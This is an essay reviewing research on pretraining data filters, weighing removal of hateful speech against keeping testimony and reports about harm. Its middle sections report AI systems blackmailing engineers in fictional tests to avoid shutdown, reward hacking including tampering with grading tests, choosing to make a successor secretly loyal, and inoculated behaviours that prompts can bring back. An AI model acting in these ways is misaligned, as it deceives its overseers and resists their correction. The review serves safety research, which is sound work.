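*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps a model to train on safe text before it encounters text about harm. Parents usually follow a similar order, teaching children to speak before teaching them about massacres, and Plato wanted his judge to develop a good character before studying injustice. The study used the same materials and model size as Maini and colleagues but varied when the rewritten texts and refusals first appeared. Some models received them from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and one group trained only on safe text throughout.

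With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those first trained on the additional material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Models trained only on safe text were the least safe, as in the earlier result. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. But when harmfulness tags steered the models' answers, starting at the beginning was usually better. Starting early also made it easier for a probe to separate safe from harmful text, particularly with the tags.

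These results favour a delay for some purposes and an early start for others. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may first need general knowledge of language and the world, while tags work better the longer a model has been trained to predict them. They also acknowledge that models given the additional material later had less time for it and so saw less of it. This difference in quantity can't fully explain the results, because more of the material didn't consistently make models safer.

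The effect on factual knowledge is less clear. Models that received the additional material from the start scored 12.7% on a trivia test, compared with 6.0% for those trained only on safe text. But in the earlier study by Maini and colleagues, training on the safest text lowered the trivia score only from 35.2% to 34.6%. General tests like these contain few questions about atrocities, so they could easily miss the knowledge a harm filter is most likely to remove.

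### An experiment that removes only speech about harm

None of these studies removed speech about harm while keeping harmful speech, or removed harmful speech while carefully keeping reports of it. Testing both would require four versions of the same training data.

| Version | Harmful speech | Speech about harm | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Kept | Kept | Raw data in the study by Maini and colleagues |
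| Accounts removed | Kept | Removed | None |
| Abuse removed | Removed | Kept | C4 without 4chan in the study by Li and colleagues, though C4's blocklist also removed some accounts of harm |
| Both removed | Removed | Removed | Texts with a score of 0 in the study by Maini and colleagues |

Comparing the last two versions would show developers whether they need a filter that distinguishes abuse from testimony about it. Both versions remove the abuse, but only one keeps the mother's testimony. If models trained on them did equally well, developers would have little reason to pay for such a filter, at least for the sake of the model's abilities. The filter would be worth having if keeping the accounts improved moral understanding without increasing compliance or toxic output.

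The version without accounts of harm would show whether a model can learn what is wrong with an insult from seeing people use it, without reading responses from its victims or critics. If the model did as well as the unfiltered one, that would suggest that such accounts add little while the abuse is still in the training data. They might still matter once the abuse is removed, so the experiment needs all four versions.

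Each filtered version would also need a comparison version with the same amount of unrelated text removed. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* shows how useful this is. Removing all the toxic sentences, 3.39% of the collection, reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of other sentences harmed performance equally, without the same drop in bias. The unrelated text should also match the removed text in length and source. Otherwise, a model trained without accounts of harm might do badly simply because its training data had fewer long news articles.

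The hardest part would be labelling the text. The GPT-4o prompt tested by Mendu and colleagues missed four in ten hateful pages. A filter that missed that many would leave so much abuse in the supposedly clean versions that it might hide real differences. Annotators would need to check large samples from every version. They would also need a category for pages with both kinds of text, such as a forum thread that contains abuse and replies to it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes a helpful way to label these pages, in which annotators consider both the harm of keeping a sentence and the harm of removing it. They marked an advertisement for cannabis sweets as harmful to keep, while one annotator objected to removing medical advice that people with a condition might need. Researchers could put pages with both kinds of harm in a separate group instead of in one of the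 four versions.

Researchers should then give all the models identical post-training and test them before and after it, because post-training may make up for what the filter removed. The tests should cover toxic output, compliance with harmful requests and recognition of abuse, with separate scores for texts that quote abuse to oppose it. They should also include the measures of moral understanding described earlier, such as judging altered cases.

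Using small models could keep the computing manageable. Each training run by Li and colleagues took less than 12 hours on 16 processors, or at most 192 processor-hours. Training models of that size on the four versions and three comparison sets, three times each, would take about 4,000 processor-hours in total. But such models are too weak for some of the tests. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing earns 25%, Li and colleagues' models scored between 31% and 33%. Small models could show whether filtering affects recognition, but researchers would need larger ones for the tests that grade explanations.

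Researchers could first run a smaller version with an invented people, such as the Dorvans. One model would train on posts that use "grusk" as an insult, another on testimony and reports that quote it, and a third on both. Nothing else in the training data would mention Dorvans, so no other text about them could skew the comparison. The researchers could then ask each model to proofread the speech about "our grusk problem" and see whether it flags the slur. Because all three models would already have learned about real slurs, this test could show what each kind of text adds about one new word, but not how well a model would do if a filter had removed every account of hatred.

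## Whether models absorb the behaviour that a text only describes

Keeping reports of hatred in the training data could also do harm. To predict a news report that quotes a candidate's hateful remarks, a model has to predict the remarks themselves, and it may then produce similar ones in other settings. The clearest evidence that models can pick up conduct they have only read about comes from models trained on texts about AI systems.

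### Accounts of misbehaving AI

An AI system is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on text about misaligned AI makes it behave that way. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, such as film robots. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. They trained two other models on the unfiltered data plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehave, and the other's described AI systems that behave well. The documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

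The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals instead of the developers'. The invented documents covered only some of these situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

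| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary web text about AI therefore seems to lead models to make worse choices. But the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the drop from 45% to 31% doesn't show that accounts of misconduct caused those choices. The model trained on filtered text may simply have learned less about what an AI assistant would do.

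Adding accounts of misbehaving AI is a more direct test, and its effect was small. Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% in the situations the documents covered and did not rise in others. The model may have learned what an AI does in those situations rather than a general tendency to misbehave. After post-training, this model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target a behaviour more easily if the model has seen more of it, as in the 4chan experiment. But when they added such documents only near the end of the base model's training, they found increases in misaligned choices that survived post-training.

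Accounts of good conduct had a much larger effect, which lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these accounts chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Many of the accounts describe an AI that considers the wrong action and rejects it, so they are partly about harm. Also removing the original text about AI made little further difference. In this experiment, a model could be trained on text about misconduct without much damage if it was also trained on enough text about AI systems that considered the same options and rejected them.

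The researchers could train each model only once, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. The six-point rise is therefore weak evidence, but the fall to 9% is too large to dismiss.

### Reward hacking and the critics

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wanted. In the experiment, run at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, researchers trained models on invented documents that described Claude either as prone to reward hacking or as never doing it. The documents discussed the behaviour but did not demonstrate it.

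In the largest model, the documents that affirmed the behaviour raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, and those that denied it lowered the rate to 3.5%. In a Claude Haiku model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the affirming documents and fell to 2.9% with the denying ones. One mid-sized model showed no increase. Both sets made the largest model reason more often about how to maximise reward, from 0.5% of responses to 7.3% after training on the affirming documents and 2.2% after training on the denying ones. Hu and colleagues think the denials had this effect because some of them argued that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward.

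Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that grade a program, but some milder effects remained. Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary and acknowledge that they used an unusually large volume of documents.

The AI Futures Project had published a scenario about misaligned AI, and some people feared that such stories would come true by entering the training data. The group's essay *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* draws on this study to answer them. It argues that post-training influences a model's conduct far more than pretraining does. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from a film. The essay adds that Hu and colleagues made their documents far more prominent than any story is among all the text on the internet.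 If the problem proved real, developers could remove such stories from the training data or add stories about good AI, and nobody would have to stop writing about the danger.

The reversal that Tice and colleagues found supports this view of post-training. The 25-point gap they found between two models with identical post-training counts against it. However, the safety examples they used were mostly about misuse and toxic language, not deception or power-seeking, so better-targeted post-training might close the gap.

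Anthropic has since given an explanation that makes Claude a less convincing example. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up earlier tests in which AI models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as believing that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on survival. Post-training at the time made it neither worse nor better. Anthropic's account of the cause is a belief, not a controlled result like that of Tice and colleagues. The company also said that demonstrations of good behaviour weren't enough, and that its best remedies taught Claude why the misaligned behaviour was wrong. If so, texts that explain why a behaviour is wrong may help counter what a model picks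 up from texts that only depict it.

### From AI misconduct to human hatred

These experiments used texts about AI, and there is good reason to expect reports about people to have less effect. Post-training teaches a model to play an AI assistant, so stories about AI assistants are an obvious guide to what an assistant would do. The report of the rally describes a politician shouting to a crowd, which gives the model no reason to expect an assistant helping someone with a recipe to talk like him.

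But models can also take on traits from human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none with AI characters, in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes insulting, and the adviser responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations on subjects the stories hadn't covered. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

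A character's feelings can also affect the behaviour of a model trained on the story. In a second experiment, the narration hinted through body language that an adviser disliked working on spreadsheets, although the adviser never said so and gave good help with them. After training on these stories, another model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant mostly adopted the habit of the helpful ones. The researchers call this the affinity effect. It makes the news report less worrying, because a man who calls his neighbours vermin is very unlike a helpful assistant. A fond memoir of a patient, learned village doctor who always made Dorvan patients wait until last may be riskier, yet a toxicity filter would be more likely to remove the news report. The affinity effect also suggests that a model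 could learn good responses from reports and testimony that show thoughtful people helping the family or objecting to the insult.

These stories were still very different from pretraining text, because language models wrote them and the researchers placed them in the assistant's own replies to fine-tune a finished model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that this difference matters. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice had this effect on all four models in the study, which then gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of general questions.

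Vetter and colleagues identified features inside the models that could produce this misbehaviour, then searched a million web pages for text that activated those features. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Answers show a model how to respond to a user, which a novel or a news report usually doesn't, so developers have reason to be careful when they rewrite harmful text as conversations. But a negative result from fine-tuning can't rule out a slower effect over a whole pretraining run.

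A model trained on testimony might absorb the witness's outlook rather than the attacker's. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training models on the reactions of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. The models took on the belief behind the reactions, and 44% to 88% of the shift remained when they no longer played that person. They still refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests. By analogy, a model trained on thousands of accounts like the mother's might become more suspicious of neighbours. That could distort its advice, but it is not the same as contempt for Dorvans.

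The evidence gives some reason to worry about sympathetic portrayals of people who do wrong, and less about reports of a hostile speaker. Nobody has yet tested this directly.

### Whether a warning helps

Reports and rebuttals surround harmful words with a frame, which is text that indicates how to interpret the passage. If models learned from frames as people do, condemning an insult would be enough to stop a model from imitating it.

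Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this with code containing security flaws. He fine-tuned a small model on several versions of this material, each mixed with sound code, and then asked it to write programs where such flaws could arise.

| Training material | Outputs with the flaw |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code marked "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
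| Explanations of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references in news and fiction | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Leaving out the code made a large difference, but the warning made almost none. The percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each comes from about 30 outputs. If so, the passing references led to only two more flawed programs than the original model's five, which could easily be chance.

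Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what tends to follow a context, not why it appeared there. But every flawed program from the model trained on warnings also carried a warning, so the model had learned the two together. The warning doesn't make a flawed program any harder to attack. By contrast, if a model trained on the rebuttal always produced "'Dorvans are vermin' is an old lie", it would repeat the words without insulting anyone. The danger is that it might learn to produce the insult without the rebuttal, and Enkhbayar's experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

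### Asking for the bad conduct

Another kind of frame works better, though it is counterintuitive. In inoculation prompting, developers put an instruction to misbehave before each bad training example and leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learns both habits. If every training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English but often still uses capitals.

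Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on it to speak Spanish everywhere. For this to work, the instruction has to describe the trait. Describing the assistant as malicious and evil greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, and so did describing its code as often containing a subtle error. A very similar instruction about writing code that didn't mention the error did not help.

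Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the technique on persuasive and toxic replies from a Reddit debating forum. Asking for "a very mean and disrespectful response" during training made the model's later replies less harassing, and worked better than the milder "Write a harassing response". An unrelated instruction to answer in English did not work as well. In most of their experiments, instructions that drew out more bad behaviour before training prevented more of it afterwards.

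In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each of the 90 questions specified an unusual format for the answer. When asked its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time.

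The technique has worked less well on harassment. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested it on several tasks, using a version that also mixes in clean examples. On one model, it reduced cheating on programming exercises from 96% to 5%. When the same model was trained on the toxic Reddit replies, the technique reduced its harassment score only from 25 to 18 out of 100. A second model's score fell from 23 to 20, and a third model's rose from 9 to 20. The harassment results are the ones closest to harmful speech, so developers shouldn't assume that a method that confines cheating will also confine abuse.

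Inoculation prompting probably works better than warnings partly because the model doesn't learn to write the framing text. The developer supplies the instruction, and the model learns only the reply. In Enkhbayar's experiment, the model learned to write the warning "DO NOT USE" itself, so it could create the context in which flawed code came next. Pretraining is more like Enkhbayar's experiment, because a model learns to predict every word of a news report, including framing such as "The candidate told Tuesday's rally that".

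### How labels leak

Inoculation may only hide a trait until something brings it back. When Dubiński and colleagues restored the original instruction, their models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. More worryingly, "When roleplaying, be funny!" could also trigger the claim, and so could "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the original. The effect varied greatly between training runs, and with a second inoculation instruction, the behaviour returned only when the new wording was very close to that instruction.

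*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the activations that different prompts produce inside a model. Prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations resemble those of the inoculation prompt, and this resemblance predicts the effect better than comparing the texts alone. A model may represent an instruction and its negation similarly because they share a subject and most of their words, even though they give opposite orders.

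Models can also learn bad behaviour from harmful material that was requested for a legitimate purpose. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate reasons, such as teaching. The model seemed well behaved in standard tests, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the researchers presented the test questions as preparation for a class. In one case, it answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4o, trained in the same way, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. An educational framing can therefore limit where bad behaviour appears without removing it, and tests that don't use that framing will miss what remains.

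O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to create a cleaner boundary with a quarantine token, a new vocabulary item that appears nowhere in ordinary text. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave unsafely in quarantine mode but not elsewhere. In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI recommends ibuprofen and rest. In a note, a researcher explains that this advice plays down signs of a possible heart attack and that the AI would normally send the user to emergency care.

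The researchers then fine-tuned the model on reckless medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in the instructions, and tested it without the token. It gave misaligned answers 21% of the time on questions like those in the training data and 17% on other tests, compared with 49% and 41% for a model that had no such preparation. But adding the words "in quarantine mode", without the token, raised the rates to 51% and 37%. "Simulation mode" and "sandbox mode" also raised them. Before the fine-tuning on reckless advice, none of these phrases had any effect.

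Other results suggest that the model only partly learned what the documents meant. Documents about a mode in which an AI brings up baking or the Golden Gate Bridge also reduced misalignment, though less. In a separate series of runs, the share of misaligned answers to familiar questions was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect negation neglect, a tendency to learn the behaviour a text describes better than the words that deny or restrict it. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better than the quarantine method on familiar questions and about as well on others, and the quarantine method was ineffective in a smaller model.

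### Marks that users cannot type

The documents about quarantine mode used the token to confine bad conduct, whereas Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, used a mark to keep knowledge that a filter might delete. Like Maini and colleagues' harmfulness tags, the mark went into the training text, here before sentences about dangerous biology. The researchers then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the mark was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent.

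Without the mark, accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while accuracy on harmless subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusal training alone reduced hazardous accuracy further, to 1.9%, but also reduced harmless accuracy to 47.9%. In a further test, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing related harmless ones. Lee and colleagues also trained the model to refuse, so the results can't be attributed to the mark alone. Still, they support the idea that a model needs to know something about a danger to distinguish it from related harmless subjects.

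Africa and Holmes also used a token that users can't type. On extreme sports advice, typing the ordinary English label made one inoculated model give misaligned answers 32% of the time. After training with the new token, that rate was only 0.1%. The method failed on harassment, and Africa and Holmes conclude that it hides the behaviour behind an input users can't enter instead of deleting it. An automated search with access to the models' parameters recovered part of the behaviour in two of three models.

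### Stories in a prompt

A text in a prompt can also change a model's answers, but only in the conversation that contains it. Training, by contrast, alters the model's parameters and can affect every later conversation.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, gave models long accounts of bullying, betrayal and unfairness before asking them moral questions. Average accuracy fell by between 12% and 31%, and first-person stories had more effect than third-person ones. In one example, an AI counsellor that would normally tell a bullied student to seek help instead suggests that it may be safer to stop expecting help. This advice is worse, though it breaks no obvious safety rule.

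These results come from giving a model the mother's testimony in a prompt and then asking for advice. They don't show that training on the testimony would have the same effect. Removing the testimony from the training data wouldn't stop users from pasting it into a prompt, and might leave the model with fewer examples of how people respond wisely to such accounts, although nobody has tested that.

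The effects of training and prompting can combine. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, training created a tendency and a later prompt brought it out. To separate the two effects, researchers need to give the same prompt to a model without that training. Dubiński and colleagues did this for insecure code, and the harmless instructions that made the inoculated models misbehave did not make the original model misbehave.

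### Quotation and condemnation as frames

Tan and colleagues' explanation suggests that quoting an insult should reduce what a model learns from it, but perhaps not by much. During training, the push to raise the correct next word's score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that word. The table uses invented probabilities for "vermin" in three contexts.

| Text before "vermin" | Probability, *p* | Push, 1 − *p* |
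|---|---|---|
| Dorvans are | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The candidate told Tuesday's rally that "Dorvans are | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Insult the Dorvans. Dorvans are | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The news report makes the insult ten times more likely but barely weakens the push. A direct request for the insult weakens it a great deal, which fits the finding that stronger instructions inoculate better. The news report still has some use, because the model also learns to connect the insult with politicians at rallies. The size of the push doesn't show how far the model will generalise beyond them.

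The position of a frame should also matter, because a model predicts each word only from the words before it. In "'Dorvans are vermin' is an old lie", the condemnation comes too late to help the model predict "vermin", whereas in "It is an old lie that Dorvans are vermin", it comes early enough. The first version still teaches the model that a rejection follows the insult, which may be useful when the model replies to a user who types the insult. Researchers could compare the two by training otherwise identical models on each version and checking how often they repeat the insult unprompted and how often they challenge it.

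Condemnation in one document may do little to change what a model learns from another. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable to a model's training text, hoping to limit the misalignment caused by later training on reward hacking. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, but it still became broadly misaligned when it learned to reward hack. Inoculation prompting prevented this in the same setting. Similarly, an essay on why slurs are wrong might improve a model's answers about slurs without changing what it learns from thousands of hostile posts.

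Jose and Stastny found that such documents worked more predictably when they introduced a new association than when they had to override an old one. An experiment with an invented people such as the Dorvans could therefore exaggerate how well condemnation works, because the model would have no earlier associations with them, whereas it would already have read many insults about real groups.

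## Remove, keep, rewrite or label

Developers who decide to filter out harmful speech still have to decide what to do with the mother's testimony. The argument for sparing it, along with other speech about harm, has five premises:

1. Speech about harm carries moral information about why something was wrong.
2. Models learn some of this information when they train on such text.
3. Other training text and later training don't replace it.
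4. Filters can spare it at an acceptable cost.
5. Sparing it doesn't bring in comparable harm.

If all five are true, training filters should distinguish harmful speech from speech about harm. Critics can challenge every one of them.

### What accounts of harm contribute

Much speech about harm contains little moral information, which is a problem for premise 1. Forty websites may carry the same two-line report of an arrest for graffiti. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, two linguistics students gave reasons for keeping or removing 500 sentences from the web. They wanted to keep 76 for their practical information, such as medical advice, and only 16 as first-person testimony. A developer who keeps flagged text may therefore preserve more medical advice than moral insight. But the premise doesn't require every page to be instructive, and developers already remove duplicates, so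 only one of the 40 reports would remain.

Premise 2 is harder to defend because no experiment has removed only speech about harm. A model might learn from testimony and rebuttals which words go with disapproval without learning the reasons for it. The best reply comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's knowledge of a subject can depend heavily on the pages about it.

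The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with about 1,200 questions on related but harmless biology. The stricter of two versions removed every document that their word list flagged, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The milder version differed only in the last stage of training, when it kept flagged documents that a classifier classified as harmless.

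The best filtered models scored close to chance on the biology questions and about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. Filtering withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as existing post-training safeguards did.

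If pages about lynching work the same way, a model trained without them would know little about the trade in souvenir postcards or the excuses mobs gave. This supports premise 2 for factual knowledge, but it doesn't show that models learn from such pages how to judge new cases.

### Whether something else could fill the gap

*Deep Ignorance* also contains a good objection to premise 3. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models, with each question, the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. With these summaries, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. By the same reasoning, a model that had never trained on the mother's testimony could search for similar accounts when it needed them.

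Searching works when somebody knows what to search for. Someone asking about a virus can name it, but a new employee who finds a knotted rope on a colleague's desk doesn't know the rope's history. If that history was also missing from a model's training data, nothing prompts the model to look it up.

Later training is a more serious alternative. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on examples of an AI declining to do wrong in situations much like those in their tests, and misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. The most efficient material was conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the examples with reasons.

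These results concern an AI's own conduct, and the researchers didn't test the method on a model whose pretraining text lacked accounts of wrongdoing. They also found that documents teach a model new facts better than conversations do. A developer who removed the history of lynching and later wanted to restore it would therefore need documents about lynching, which are speech about harm and very similar to the text that was removed.

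### The cost of reading carefully

Premise 4 concerns money as well as accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that whether data is harmful depends on context, and that filtering is harder because the web contains many languages and moderation has cultural biases.

Filtering in stages reduces the computing time needed to take context into account. Suppose a word list sends a tenth of 9.7 billion web pages to a small classifier, which sends a tenth of those to a language model. At the speeds reported for Common Corpus, the classifier would take 34 days on one machine and the language model 137 days, whereas running the language model on all the pages would take almost 38 years. But staged filters are better at keeping testimony than at catching politely worded hatred. For example, "Would you let a Dorvan near your kitchen?" contains no listed word, so it would never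 reach the language model.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

A filter can keep a harmful page or remove a harmless account. Let *H* be the damage from keeping a page of harmful speech, *B* the loss from removing an account, and *p* the probability that a flagged page is harmful speech. Removing the page is worthwhile if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *H*/*B* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

Under the earlier estimate for hate and violence in C4, 60% of the pages that a decent filter removed would be speech about harm, so *p* is 0.4. The filter would then do more good than harm only if a hateful page did more than one and a half times as much damage as losing a page of speech about harm. If 75% of the removed pages were speech about harm, a hateful page would have to do more than three times as much damage.

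The harm done by removing or keeping a page depends on how many similar pages are in the data. Losing one of ten thousand reports about a famous massacre hardly matters, but if the only account of a massacre in a small village is removed, the model won't learn that it happened. Likewise, one more copy of "Dorvans are vermin" adds little to the thousands already there. A developer could therefore filter more strictly on subjects that many pages cover and more leniently on rare ones.

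EleutherAI's researchers think filtering too little is the more common problem, because removing nearly a tenth of the documents had little effect on most of their tests. Those tests cover common sense, language and academic subjects, so they would hardly detect a loss of testimony. Even so, the stricter filter slightly lowered scores on one test of general knowledge. The milder version, which kept harmless biology in its last stage, caused no notable drop. This is modest evidence for premise 4, since keeping harmless pages on a dangerous subject was practical and did some good.

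Mistakes also affect some groups more than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, the word list used for C4 flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who aren't transgender. For women and men, the figures were 61% and 47%. Because the sample included only flagged sentences, these figures don't show how often filters remove mentions of each group from web text as a whole. The disparity also depends on the word list, since a list of racial and misogynist slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of others.

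The two students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences filters flagged. This is probably not a good estimate for all removed text, because the researchers deliberately included many cases on which automated systems disagreed. The students also agreed with each other only moderately after correcting for chance. Still, the result gives developers a reason to check what their filters remove, group by group, before assuming that mistakes are rare.

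Removing less doesn't guarantee fairness. If most of what the web contains about Dorvans is insults, keeping everything gives a model a hostile picture of them, but removing every page with an insult leaves it with little information about them. Removing the abusive pages but keeping Dorvans' testimony and their neighbours' objections is fairer than either, provided the filter recognises such testimony and objections as reliably for Dorvans as for other groups.

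### Knowledge and tendencies

The experiment by Tice and colleagues is the best evidence against premise 5. Removing text about AI, much of it speech about harm, made misaligned choices less common. But adding accounts of well-behaved AI, without removing anything, reduced them much more. Adding those accounts only in the last tenth of the base model's training achieved most of the benefit. The method lowered average scores on ability tests by at most four percentage points. If reports of hatred have a similar bad influence, a developer could try adding accounts of people who objected to it. No one has tested this for hatred between people.

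EleutherAI found that filtering produced a lasting gap in models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests. When EleutherAI's researchers ran fine-tuning attacks on models from the Maini study, the filtered models did not consistently resist them better than the unfiltered ones.

They conjecture that the difference is between knowledge and tendencies. Instructions for growing a pathogen are precise and come from a small number of documents, so a model that hasn't read those documents can't guess the instructions. Insulting people takes no special knowledge, and a model that has read about rats and neighbours can already call a neighbour a rat. For tendencies such as toxicity, knowing what the bad behaviour looks like may help a model avoid it.

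Filtering does affect tendencies. It halved toxic output in the experiment by Longpre and colleagues and reduced misaligned choices in the one by Tice and colleagues. But those experiments measured how often a model misbehaves when nobody has tampered with it, while EleutherAI's conjecture concerns whether someone can bring the behaviour back. A filter may make a model misbehave less often without making it hard to corrupt, whereas a model that lacks a dangerous recipe stays harmless for longer even when someone tries to misuse it.

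### When the writer's stance doesn't matter

Suppose a newspaper condemns a poisoning and prints the complete method for making the poison. The article is speech about harm, but a model trained on it could still pass on the method. The same is true of a court judgment or a victim's memoir that includes the steps. For this kind of danger, a filter has to assess what someone could do with the information, regardless of the writer's attitude.

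Personal details raise the same problem as weapons. If a reporter sympathetic to the Dorvan family prints their address, a hostile reader can use it as easily as if a neighbour had posted it. Reflection AI removes sensitive personal details from all of Beam's pretraining text, even when the writer meant well.

A developer could delete the quantities and steps from the article and keep the account of the crime, using a filter like the one Rathi and Radford tested on medical text, which removes individual words and phrases. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filters struggle with knowledge that has both good and bad uses, but still consider filtering the safer choice while post-training safeguards are weak. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This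 lowered a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to chance, and preserved its useful abilities.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) instead confines dangerous knowledge to separate modules inside the model. A developer can switch these on for a trusted laboratory and off for everyone else. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says it hasn't tested the method on its largest models or used it in Claude. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. That would be a serious obstacle to confining knowledge of hatred to a module. A model that couldn't explain the mother's distress with that module switched off would be of little use to her.

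### Four policies at their best

The simplest policy is to remove both harmful speech and speech about harm. It requires no judgement about anyone's stance, and nobody can get an insult past the filter by putting it in quotation marks. EleutherAI's results suggest that developers can filter out a good deal of text without making a model less capable in general, and they can supply some of the missing facts through search. The policy would suit a model that only writes spreadsheet formulas, but it suits a general assistant badly, because people will ask about subjects that are mostly missing from its training data, and it may not recognise when a question involves one of those subjects.

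Keeping both harmful speech and speech about harm, then correcting the model's behaviour afterwards, avoids deleting the wrong pages and preserves even the pamphlet that Mill would want a reader to confront. The best support for this policy comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained a base model on documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AI. This training cut the model's rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind lasted through further training.

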